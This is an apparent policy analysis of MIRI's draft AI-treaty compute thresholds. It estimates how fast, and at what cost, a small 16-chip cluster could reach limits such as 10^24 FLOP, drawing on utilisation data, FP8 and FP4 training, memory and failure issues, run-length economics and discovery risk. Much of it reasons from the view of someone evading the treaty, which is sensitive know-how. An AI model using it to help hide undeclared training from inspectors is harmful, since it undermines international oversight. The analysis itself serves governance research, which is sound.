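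One person may estimate that 16 H100s take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP and another that they take four, and both can be right. They may have assumed different number formats, or the same format but counted its operations differently.

### How many chips a deadline requires

Someone planning a training run usually starts from a deadline and works out how many chips to get. For this purpose the formula becomes:

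chips = threshold ÷ (time × peak speed × utilisation)

Under MIRI's assumptions, 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days. Finishing within a year requires 32 H100s, within 90 days 130, and within 30 days 390. These clusters are respectively two, eight and about 24 times the size of the undeclared allowance.

Reaching the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP takes a tenth as many chips. Thirteen H100s can reach it in 90 days, which is within the allowance, and 39 can do so in 30 days. Four H100s, half of a standard server, can reach the Monitored Threshold in a month. Reaching the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold in 90 days takes 1,300 H100s.

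*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) applies this version of the formula to national projects in Brazil and Mexico. It assumes FP8 on H100s at 55.2% utilisation, a little more optimistic than MIRI, and considers training runs of 90 and 150 days. Its results range from about 350 H100s for 150 days to more than 2,200 A100s, the previous generation of Nvidia chip, for 90 days. These two figures seem inconsistent, because by the study's own formula the H100s would perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP and the A100s only 3 × 10^24. If the 350 H100s were also meant to run for 90 days, both clusters would perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Under MIRI's assumptions, performing that much computation in 90 days would take about 390 H100s.

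### What the two-year run would cost

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 per chip. That is too much for nearly all hobbyists but not a large sum for an organisation. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to one at a well-funded university lab.

Electricity adds much less. An H100's own rating is 700 watts, so 16 of them account for about 11 kW. The servers also need power for their processors, memory and fans, and Parshall estimates that two eight-chip servers draw about 16 kW in practice. Cooling typically adds another 30–110%. Parshall uses 60%, which brings the total to about 26 kW at the electricity meter. Over 731 days, that comes to:

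26 kW × 731 days × 24 hours ≈ 456,000 kWh

At an assumed price of 15 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the whole run costs about $68,000. Each one-cent change in that price changes the total by about $4,600. If the cluster trained in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation and took five years, the electricity would cost about $170,000, a third of the price of the chips. Newer hardware uses less electricity. By Parshall's figures, an air-cooled server with eight B200s draws about 18 kW including cooling, and in FP8 at 50% utilisation it would finish in 21 months and use about 280,000 kWh.

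Chips and electricity for the two-year run therefore cost roughly $570,000, excluding staff, data, networking and repairs. MIRI's estimate for a run of 10^24 FLOP is higher, around a million dollars, because it uses rental prices. Scher and colleagues take the cloud company CoreWeave's October 2025 price for B200s and assume 50% utilisation in FP8. The run then takes about 123,000 B200-hours, which implies a price of about $8 an hour. Buying is cheaper for someone willing to run the chips continuously for two years, and the buyer still has the chips afterwards, though they will have lost much of their value.

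Once someone owns the chips, breaking the lower limits costs very little. The electricity costs about $700 for 10^22 FLOP and about $7,000 for 10^23. These amounts would not deter an owner of 16 H100s from passing the Monitored Threshold without permission or from giving a downloaded model more training than the draft allows.

Training a model faster costs more because it requires more chips. The electricity cost of a 10^24 FLOP run stays about the same however many H100s are used, because the total number of chip-hours does not change. At MIRI's 2025 price, a one-year run needs about $1 million worth of H100s, a 90-day run $4 million and a 30-day run $12 million.

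## How fast can a small cluster train in practice?

MIRI's two-year estimate for 10^24 FLOP assumes that each of the 16 H100s does useful training arithmetic at about 990 trillion FLOP/s, half the chip's FP8 peak. Scher and colleagues call this "realistic but optimistic", but published measurements suggest that real training is usually slower. H100s training ordinary dense models in FP8 usually reach about 740 trillion FLOP/s, or 37–38% of peak. Even Nvidia's 2024 entry in an industry speed contest, which used 512 H100s, reached only 904 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

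### Measured speeds

Most of the figures below are benchmarks, short runs by engineers who have tuned the software for one model. Some come from the tables in Nvidia's *Performance*. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) analyses others from Nvidia's internal H100 cluster. Two rows come from complete small training runs. *Neurograf v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes five Romanian language models trained on four H100s at a physics institute, and nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's compact open-source training program, has a public log of runs on eight H100s.

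| Model | H100s | Format | Utilisation | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, 560 million to 6 billion parameters | 4 | 16-bit | 42–52% | 413–514 | Rotaru |
| nanochat baseline | 8 | 16-bit | 50% | 495 | nanochat |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | FP8 | 38% | 744 | Nvidia |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | 16-bit | 54.5% | 539 | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 70B | 64 | FP8 | 38% | 754 | Patel and Nishball |
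| GPT-3 175B | 512 | FP8 | 46% | 904 | Nvidia |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,024 | FP8 | 37–40% | 737–784 | Nvidia |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | 16-bit | 53.7% | 531 | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 70B | 2,048 | FP8 | 35.5% | 703 | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B, Meta's own run | 16,000 | 16-bit | 41% | 405 | Patel and Nishball |

Utilisation percentages for 16-bit and FP8 are measured against different peaks. Llama 3 70B trains 40% faster in FP8 than in 16-bit, but its utilisation is lower because the FP8 peak is twice as high. MIRI applies a utilisation of 50%, which is ordinary for 16-bit, to FP8, where a well-tuned dense model reaches about three-quarters of the speed that figure implies.

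Training Llama 3 70B on 64 chips instead of 2,048 raises the speed per chip by only 7% in FP8 and 1–2% in 16-bit. Meta's run on 16,000 chips was about a quarter slower per chip than a benchmark of the same model on up to 2,304, though a real run and a benchmark aren't strictly comparable. A small cluster avoids the slowdown of the very largest runs but is only slightly faster per chip than a cluster of a few hundred chips.

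Mixture-of-experts models train much more slowly. In Nvidia's April 2026 software release, which tested two of them on 16 H100s in FP8, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B ran at 205 trillion FLOP/s per chip (10% of peak) and Nvidia's own Nemotron 3 Nano at 323 trillion (16%). These results slightly overstate real training speed, because Nvidia forces tokens to spread evenly among the experts. Utilization is also low on large clusters. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip (19%) for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s.

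Real projects on hundreds of chips often fall well short of the benchmarks. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% utilization in a 16-bit format for further training of small Qwen3 models on up to 400 H100s. The Italian model in *EngGPT2* (2026) averaged 21% on up to 512 A100s, with peaks of 31%. A later stage on 64 A100s averaged about 8%. Rotaru's five runs together averaged 45% with code that stayed close to nanochat. Small clusters need less elaborate software, so an amateur team may lose less efficiency on 16 chips than on 400.

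### What lowers utilisation

How much time chips lose exchanging data depends on how often they do it and over which links. Inside a server, H100s communicate at up to 900 GB/s. A cluster of 16 has only two servers, so most of its traffic can stay on these fast links. The chips can also exchange data less often if each processes many small batches before the model updates. For Rotaru's 6-billion-parameter model, each chip processed 256 small batches per update, and updates came about 46 seconds apart.

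Small clusters still lose speed inside each chip, because the arithmetic has to wait for memory and each operation takes a little time to start, however small it is. Rotaru's smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reached only 12% of the chips' peak speed for this reason. The models with between 560 million and 3.2 billion parameters reached 48–52%, but the 6-billion-parameter model reached only 42%, probably because of pressure on memory and communication.

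In a mixture-of-experts model, the arithmetic per token depends on the number of parameters in use, but much of the overhead depends on the total number of parameters. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* that adding experts slowed their early training runs, although the useful work per token barely changed. The system still had to store every expert, synchronise its gradients (the directions in which to adjust its parameters) and update it. After a redesign, their largest production configuration ran at 858 trillion FLOP/s per chip on 512 B300s, 19% of the FP8 peak.

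Chips also lose time when a run restarts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports utilisation of 21% in steady operation, but 18% including the warm-up after restarts. Small clusters restart less often because they have fewer parts to fail.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. During 2024, Nvidia's engineers raised utilisation when training GPT-3 on 128 H100s from 34% to 54% in 16-bit and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. Progress on dense models has since stalled on the H100. Llama 3 70B on 64 H100s stayed between 719 and 736 trillion FLOP/s across five software releases from late 2025 to April 2026. Mixture-of-experts models have more room to improve. Qwen3 30B on 16 H100s went from 118 to 208 trillion FLOP/s between two consecutive releases.

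### Does FP8 training work?

Developers have trained models above the Strict Threshold in FP8, the best-known being DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Eight bits cover a narrow range of values, so developers multiply groups of numbers by a shared scale factor to fit them into that range. B200s can do this scaling in hardware for blocks of 32 numbers, using a format called MXFP8, while H100s have to do it in software.

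*Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens in MXFP8 with one trained in 16-bit. The models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, differed by less than 0.5% throughout training. Each run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6 × N × D formula, which is close to MIRI's Strict Threshold. The researchers simulated MXFP8 on 16-bit hardware, so the result is evidence about model quality, not training speed.

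FP8 can also fail late in a run. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching the 8-billion-parameter version of a Swiss model to FP8 after 8 trillion tokens, which made training 26% faster. Training looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) rose substantially, and the developers went back to 16-bit. They later got FP8 to work by changing the order of some layers. Someone with 16 H100s would take months to train a large model on 300 billion tokens, so a failure this late could waste months of training.

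The measured speed-up from training in FP8 instead of 16-bit is well below the factor of two in the chip's specifications. Nvidia measured speed-ups of 1.30 times for Llama 3 8B and 1.53 times for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s, and 1.28 to 1.37 times with MXFP8 on B200s. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports a smaller gain, with FP8 cutting training time by 7–22% for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

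Schultheis and Alistarh (2025) explain in *LLMQ* why training with FP8 is less than twice as fast as training in 16-bit. In their 7-billion-parameter model, about a tenth of the arithmetic stays in 16-bit, which would keep the speed-up below two even if converting numbers to FP8 took no time. Conversion adds further delay because the chip has to find the largest value in each set of numbers, rescale the set and rearrange some of the data. FP8 made their software about 50% faster on larger models.

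Schultheis and Alistarh's software trained a 32-billion-parameter model in FP8 at 51% utilisation on four Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards. A 4090 has only a sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed but nearly a third of its memory bandwidth, so its arithmetic units are easier to keep busy. They estimate that four of these cards, which cost about $8,000 in total, could train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks. That is 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the same workstation would pass MIRI's Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a little over six months.

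### Does FP4 training work?

FP4 training requires the newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). In the largest test, described in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, again about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, using NVFP4, its own version of the format. The model's loss stayed slightly above that of an FP8 model, but it did about equally well on most tests of ability.

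Other experiments show how much the results of FP4 training depend on the recipe. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on a trillion tokens each. With the last 15% of layers in 16-bit, the dense model's final loss was within 1.2% of the 16-bit loss, and the mixture of experts' was within 0.81%. With every layer in FP4, the dense model's training broke down after 300 billion tokens. Weaker recipes often looked better at first, and the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model was trained with ten FP4 recipes, and after 160 billion tokens the losses were between 0.9% and 6.5% above the 16-bit loss.

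Closing a 1% gap in loss can take far more than 1% extra compute, because loss falls slowly as compute rises. According to the curve Rotaru fitted to the Romanian models, lowering the largest model's error by 1.3% would take a model 1.2 times as big, and so about 20% more compute on the same data. The curve comes from five small models and may not apply to others, but it suggests that a 1% increase in loss from FP4 could cancel a speed-up of 15 or 20%.

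The speed-up from training in FP4 instead of FP8 varies by chip and model, and is sometimes small. Nvidia tested Llama 3 70B on 64 Blackwell chips of each of two kinds, those in its GB200 rack systems and those in its GB300 systems. FP4 was 18% faster than the quickest FP8 recipe on the GB200 (2,201 against 1,861 trillion FLOP/s per chip) and 41% faster on the GB300 (3,321 against 2,355). Both FP4 speeds are less than a quarter of the chips' peak. For Nemotron 3 Super, a mixture-of-experts model, FP4 was only 2–4% faster than MXFP8 in Nvidia's August 2026 release.

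### The memory limit

Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 GB, which is too little for the conventional way of training the model that would make best use of 10^24 FLOP. The usual rule, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula for training compute gives:

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

N = √(10^24 ÷ 120) ≈ 91 billion parameters, and D ≈ 1.8 trillion tokens

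Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take two bytes each in a 16-bit format. A more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter takes four, and the two running averages that the standard training method keeps for each parameter together take eight. For 91 billion parameters this comes to about 1,460 GB, not counting activations, the intermediate results that the chips store during the forward pass for use in the backward pass.

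Several techniques reduce the accelerator memory that training needs. Schultheis and Alistarh keep the optimizer's running averages and the main copy of the parameters in 16-bit and the working copy in FP8. With a 16-bit gradient, that is nine bytes per parameter, or about 820 GB for the 91-billion-parameter model. Their software can also move data to the server's ordinary memory, which MIRI's limit on accelerator memory doesn't cover. This let them fit a 32-billion-parameter model, which would need 512 GB by the 16-byte rule, on four gaming cards with 96 GB between them.

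A 16-chip cluster could keep the 32-bit copy and the averages, about 1.1 TB, in ordinary memory with little slowdown, because the chips need them only when the model updates. If each update covers 2.1 million tokens, as it did for Rotaru's larger models, the arithmetic takes about 97 seconds at 740 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Moving the 1.1 TB in and out at an assumed 25 GB/s per chip adds five or six seconds, which slows training by 6% at most.

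Another option is to discard activations and recalculate them when needed. Tao and colleagues found that doing this for every layer lowers peak memory by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth, which would extend the run by a quarter.

The owner can also train a smaller model on more data. A 40-billion-parameter model needs 640 GB by the 16-byte rule and reaches 10^24 FLOP after 4.2 trillion tokens, about 100 per parameter. This takes more than twice as much text as training a 91-billion-parameter model with the same compute. The smaller model will be somewhat worse, but probably not by much, because error changes little with model size near the optimum. Rotaru's 3.2-billion-parameter model answered 67.4% of questions about Romania correctly, against 69.9% for the 6-billion-parameter one trained on the same text. The smaller model was trained with about half the compute, so the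 gap would probably be narrower with equal compute. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, and developers often choose them for that reason. The 8-billion-parameter model in the MXFP8 experiment was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Memory is a more serious obstacle to modifying large existing models. DeepSeek-V3 has about 670 billion parameters in total, and retraining all of them would take nearly 11 TB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, or 6 TB at nine bytes. A cluster of 16 H100s would have to keep most of that data outside the chips or adjust only a small part of the model. Training a large mixture-of-experts model from scratch runs into the same problem, so a dense model is the natural choice for a small cluster.

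### Hardware failures

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. That is one every three hours, or about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, sixteen chips would have one every four months, or five or six over MIRI's two-year run and seven or eight if the run takes 2.7 years.

Each interruption causes little delay if the software regularly saves the state of the training run. Rotaru trained the 6-billion-parameter model in jobs of about six days, starting each from the previous job's saved state. If every failure stopped a 16-chip cluster for a week, a 2.7-year run would take about 5% longer.

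Replacing a broken chip could be harder. Under MIRI's draft, broken chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, so an owner at the limit could not legally add a replacement without involving the authorities. In the worst case, where every failure destroyed a chip and the owner never replaced any, the run would take about 3.6 years instead of 2.7, provided the remaining chips kept their efficiency. Many interruptions require only a restart, so the real delay should be much shorter.

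Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that GB200 racks were too unreliable for the largest training runs, mainly because of the copper backplane that connects their 72 chips. A cluster within MIRI's limit is far too small to contain such a rack.

### A realistic range

For a dense model on 16 H100s, a defensible range is 440 to 900 trillion FLOP/s per chip, with a best estimate of about 740 trillion. The cluster would then run at 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, compared with MIRI's figure of 1.58 × 10^16.

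| Training on 16 H100s | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's assumption, FP8 at 50% | 990 | 2 years |
| Dense model, FP8, contest-level tuning | 904 | 2.2 years |
| Dense model, FP8, typical benchmark | 740 | 2.7 years |
| Dense model, 16-bit, good benchmark | 540 | 3.7 years |
| Dense model, 16-bit, average of Rotaru's runs | 443 | 4.5 years |
| Mixture of experts, FP8 | 205–323 | 6–10 years |

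On H100s, nearly every correction lengthens the two-year figure. Measured FP8 speeds add about eight months, and falling back to 16-bit adds another one to two years. Failures and memory shortages together might add 5–10% if the owner handles them well. Better software can shorten training, but only slightly for dense models. A competent team using FP8 should therefore expect training to take about three years. The lower thresholds remain easy to reach, taking about ten days for 10^22 FLOP and just over three months for 10^23.

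Newer chips bring the time back down to about two years if they train in FP4. Seven B200s, about the most that MIRI's limits allow, would need 2.9 years at the FP8 speed that Nvidia measured for Llama 3 8B on eight B200s. At the GB200's FP4 speed they would need 2.1 years, twice as long as at 50% utilisation. Four B300s at the GB300's FP4 speed would need 2.4 years, compared with 14 months at 50% utilisation.

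Nvidia's benchmark tables don't yet include its newest chip, Rubin. The looser way of scoring Rubins allows at most three. If those three also reached a quarter of their FP4 peak, they would pass the Strict Threshold in about 14 months.

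## How long is one training run worth continuing?

A team with 16 H100s and good software would need about 2.7 years to train a model with 10^24 FLOP. Chips and training methods improve during that time, so a rival who starts a year or two later may end up with the better model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates that, at its assumed rates of progress in hardware and training methods, a team planning a run longer than 14 to 15 months would do better to start later.

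### Starting now or waiting

A developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline can either buy chips today and train until the deadline, or wait, get more speed for the same money, and train for less time.

If a run would last L years and the speed that a dollar buys grows at a rate of g per year, then postponing the start by one day, with the end date fixed, cuts the training time by a fraction 1/(365 × L) and raises the speed by a fraction g/365. The delay therefore increases the total compute if the run would last longer than 1/g years.

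Calculus gives the same answer. If the developer starts at time t and the deadline is D, the total compute is:

compute = H × e^(g × t) × (D − t)

H is the speed that the budget buys today, and e^(g × t) is the factor by which that speed has grown by the start of the run. Setting the derivative with respect to t equal to zero gives D − t = 1/g.

Better chips are only one reason to wait. Methods also improve, and budgets grow. These improvements multiply, since twice the money and twice the speed per dollar buy four times the speed, so their growth rates add:

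T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the longest run worth starting, in years. g_H is the growth rate of computing speed per dollar. g_S is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each operation. g_I is the growth rate of spending on a training run.

Published figures usually give growth as a yearly factor, such as 3× a year. The formula uses a continuous rate, like interest that compounds at every moment. This rate is the natural logarithm (ln) of the yearly factor, so 3× a year becomes ln 3, or about 1.10 per year.

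Sevilla and colleagues put g_H at 0.281, because speed per dollar was doubling about every two and a half years. If nothing else improves, the longest worthwhile run is 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress, which they took from a study of image recognition, shortens it to 1.2 years, and then adding the rapid growth in budgets shortens it to six and a half months.

### The bound today and under a treaty

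Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, applies the formula to current growth rates and to slower rates that might follow from MIRI's draft agreement. Rahman works at MIRI and chose the slower rates after corresponding with the people who wrote the draft. The agreement is meant to stop progress in chips and algorithms completely, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and assumes that spending grows only as fast as the economy.

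| | Today, per year | Continuous rate | Under the treaty, per year | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per dollar (g_H) | 1.37× | 0.315 | 1.06× | 0.058 |
| Algorithms (g_S) | 3× | 1.099 | 1.5× | 0.405 |
| Spending (g_I) | 3.5× | 1.253 | 1.03× | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 2.67 | | 0.493 |
| Longest worthwhile run | | 4.5 months | | 740 days |

The treaty figure is almost the same as the 731 days that 16 H100s need for 10^24 FLOP under MIRI's assumptions. The match is a coincidence, since one number comes from assumed growth rates and the other from the speed of a chip. But it means that a run this long, which makes no economic sense today, could make sense under the treaty. In four and a half months, 16 H100s perform only about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, even at MIRI's optimistic speed.

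A ban that slows progress also makes long training runs more worthwhile because, as Rahman points out, existing chips and methods would stay at the frontier for longer. Even without a treaty, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* argues that developers might attempt runs longer than a year if they expected slower progress or investment, though such runs are unlikely under current conditions.

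The size of the effect depends mostly on algorithms, which account for more than 80% of the treaty sum. With the other two treaty rates unchanged, the bound varies as follows:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|
| 3× (no slowdown) | 10 months |
| 2× | 15 months |
| 1.5× (Rahman's assumption) | 2 years |
| 1.25× | 3.2 years |
| None | 11 years |

A more effective ban on research makes a secret run worth continuing for longer. But the ban still helps, because it limits how good a model the evader can train with a given amount of compute.

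At measured speeds the run takes 2.7 years rather than two, which exceeds the 740-day bound. Under the treaty rates, the formula still gives almost no reason to avoid the run, because effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods) changes slowly around the ideal length. A 2.7-year run delivers 96% as much effective compute by its deadline as a run of the ideal length. At today's rates it would deliver less than 2% as much as a run of the ideal length, which is a strong reason against such a run now.

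### How long real runs last

No well-known training run has come close to two years. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's database.

| Model | Year | Length of run (days) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 | 2019 | 296 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 90 | 9.3 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10^24 |
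| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 2025 | 133 | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 33 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 21 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

A two-year run would last two and a half times as long as OpenAI Five's, the longest in the database, and four times as long as Falcon-180B's, the longest of any language model. MIRI is therefore right to call a two-year run unprecedented.

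The training run for GPT-NeoX-20B, a model from the open-source research group EleutherAI, is the closest match to what a small cluster could do today. Its compute and duration imply an average speed of 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, almost exactly what 16 H100s attain in practice with FP8. EleutherAI stopped the run after three months, just short of 10^23 FLOP. Reaching the Strict Threshold at that speed would have taken more than ten times as long.

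The two runs from 2026 were short because their developers used many chips. The compute figures for both come from the 6 × N × D formula. The startup Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, with 13 billion parameters active per token, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The run took 33 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's B300 chips and cost $20 million, nearly half of all the money Arcee had raised, according to Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B*. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pre-training MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens with about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. The report's figures for lost time imply that this took about 510 hours, or 21 days, not counting later stages of training, according to the reference page *MAI-1*.

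Neither of these models is among the largest of its time. Epoch AI found that training time for language models that were among the five largest at release has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Its updated bound on how long a run is worth continuing is 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to 14 months. The bound leaves out growing budgets because developers can now add newly bought chips during a run. If the trend continues, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, although the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

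### Do developers reason this way?

Developers do not seem to have weighed the length of a run against better hardware. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a paper from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch and Harvard students, tests the argument on 95 past runs. The longest lasted six months, which was consistent with every version of the bound except the strictest, which was 5.4 months at the time. But on average, developers used chips that were two and a half years old and gave about half the speed per dollar of the best available. Longer runs also got far more compute per dollar of hardware, so many developers could have got more for their money by training for longer.

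Part of the explanation is that new chips come out every year or two, so delaying a three-month run by a few weeks usually doesn't give access to a better chip. Developers can also use or rent out their chips after a run, so a short run doesn't waste the purchase price. In a reply to the study, a researcher from Epoch agreed that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the disadvantages of releasing late, but still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold as long as progress stays fast.

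A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The longest training run* points out that developers can also upgrade during a run, by resuming a saved run with better hardware or even a better learning method. Sevilla and colleagues consider the case where a developer keeps buying new chips as the budget grows. The growing budget then gives no reason to delay, and the bound goes back up to 3.6 years if only hardware improves. In a case they added in May 2026, methods improve too but the developer has to keep the ones chosen at the start, and the bound is 10.2 months. The bound for a developer who can update some of the methods partway through would be between these two figures.

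### Someone confined to 16 chips

The formula fits the owner of a small undeclared cluster less well than it fits a frontier developer. Under MIRI's cluster limit, waiting for newer chips brings little extra speed except through shorter number formats. A bigger budget doesn't help either, because the owner can't add chips without exceeding the limit. Dropping g_H and g_I for these reasons leaves only algorithmic progress. The bound becomes 1/1.099 years, or about 11 months, at today's rate, and 1/0.405 years, or about two and a half years, at the treaty rate.

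The owner may also have no deadline and simply want, as early as possible, a model as good as today's methods would produce with 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms improve by 3× a year, the fastest plan is to wait about a year and then train for 11 months. The model would be ready after 1.9 years, compared with 2.7 if training started at once, and the run would take only about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the Strict Threshold. If algorithms improve by 1.5× a year, waiting saves a few days at most.

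Better algorithms don't help someone whose only goal is to perform 10^24 operations, because the threshold is defined by the number of operations, regardless of what they achieve. For that person, starting later on the same cluster always means finishing later.

Continuing a run is also a different decision from starting one, because once the owner has bought the chips, another month of training costs only about $2,800 in electricity. Stopping makes sense if the model has almost stopped improving, or if a new run with better methods would soon overtake it. Fear of a competitor's release matters much less, because under the ban no competitor could lawfully train a larger model without an exemption.

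### The risk of discovery

A long run gives the authorities more time to find it. MIRI notes that a 730-day run "might be detected". Parshall uses the two-year bound as the deadline for inspectors to find a hidden cluster, because the growth rates in the formula also determine how quickly compute done in secret loses its value.

The formula can include this risk. If the chance of discovery stays constant while the cluster is running, and discovery means losing everything, it acts like a fourth growth rate:

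T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I + h)

Here h is the continuous rate of discovery. For example, a 20% chance of discovery per year gives h = −ln 0.8, or 0.223. The table uses Rahman's treaty rates for the other three terms. Its last column shows the chance that a 2.7-year run finishes undiscovered.

| Chance of discovery per year | Longest worthwhile run | Chance of completing 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
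| 0% | 740 days | 100% |
| 10% | 610 days | 75% |
| 20% | 510 days | 55% |
| 50% | 308 days | 16% |

If the yearly chance of discovery is above 39%, it shortens the time a run is worth continuing more than the other three terms combined. Penalties would shorten it further, since the calculation includes only the loss of the run itself. For an evader under a treaty, the chance of getting caught could therefore easily matter more than the pace of technical progress.

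The evader could finish sooner by using more chips, but Rahman points out that a larger operation costs more and has more sites that someone might notice, which favours training slowly on less hardware. Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to accept the longer exposure and train for up to the full two years.

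## What could a model trained at these levels do?

An evader who runs 16 H100s for two or three years can train a model with about 10^24 FLOP. In late 2026, the best models trained with that much compute score about as well on benchmarks as OpenAI's GPT-5 did at a low effort setting in August 2025, and worse than the best models available for download. But developers keep getting more capability out of the same compute, so a run of this size would produce a better model each year.

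A training threshold is meant to prevent dangerous models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) defines a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help someone develop a model that could, or become capable of either through modification. Barnett, who works at MIRI, does not think existing systems meet this definition.

### Known models on the scale

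Scher and colleagues compare their Strict Threshold with two open models that were near the frontier in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes another Chinese model, with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The best-documented newer examples are the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The institute released the models along with their training data and code. The K2-Horizon figures below come from the 6 × N × D formula and cover all training before the final fine-tuning.

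| Training compute (FLOP) | Model | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^22 | K2-Horizon 0.9B | 2026 |
| 9 × 10^22 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 |
| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 2020 |
| 3 × 10^23 | gpt-oss-20B | 2025 |
| 7 × 10^23 | K2-Horizon 36B-A4B | 2026 |
| 1.0 × 10^24 | K2-Horizon 7B | 2026 |
| 1.3 × 10^24 | Trinity Large | 2026 |
| 2.4 × 10^24 | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 2026 |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 |
| 3 × 10^24 | Kimi K2 | 2025 |
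| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B | 2025 |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 2023 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 |
| 3.5 × 10^26 | Grok 3 | 2025 |

A model's position in this table is a poor guide to its ability unless you also know how old the model is. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20B took about the same amount of compute to train, but the newer gpt-oss-20B does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

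K2-Horizon 7B is close to what the owner of a small cluster could train. It is a dense model, and training it on 16 H100s would take about 2.7 years at the speeds dense models reach in practice. Its training compute is almost exactly at the Strict Threshold, and slightly over if the fine-tuning or the output layer is counted. The 36B-A4B model has 36 billion parameters but uses fewer than 5 billion for each token, which keeps it clearly below the threshold. It would probably still take longer to train on 16 H100s than the 7B model, because mixtures of experts run so inefficiently on that hardware.

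### How good these models are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into its Progress Index. Its *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists K2-Horizon 36B-A4B at 281 and K2-Horizon 7B at 263, both ahead of Google's Gemma 4 31B at 254. In April, Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at low effort on a different index, the Intelligence Index, according to the company's *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026). These results put models trained with 10^24 FLOP or less roughly 15 months behind the frontier. The comparison is loose because it combines two indexes and GPT-5 did better at higher effort.

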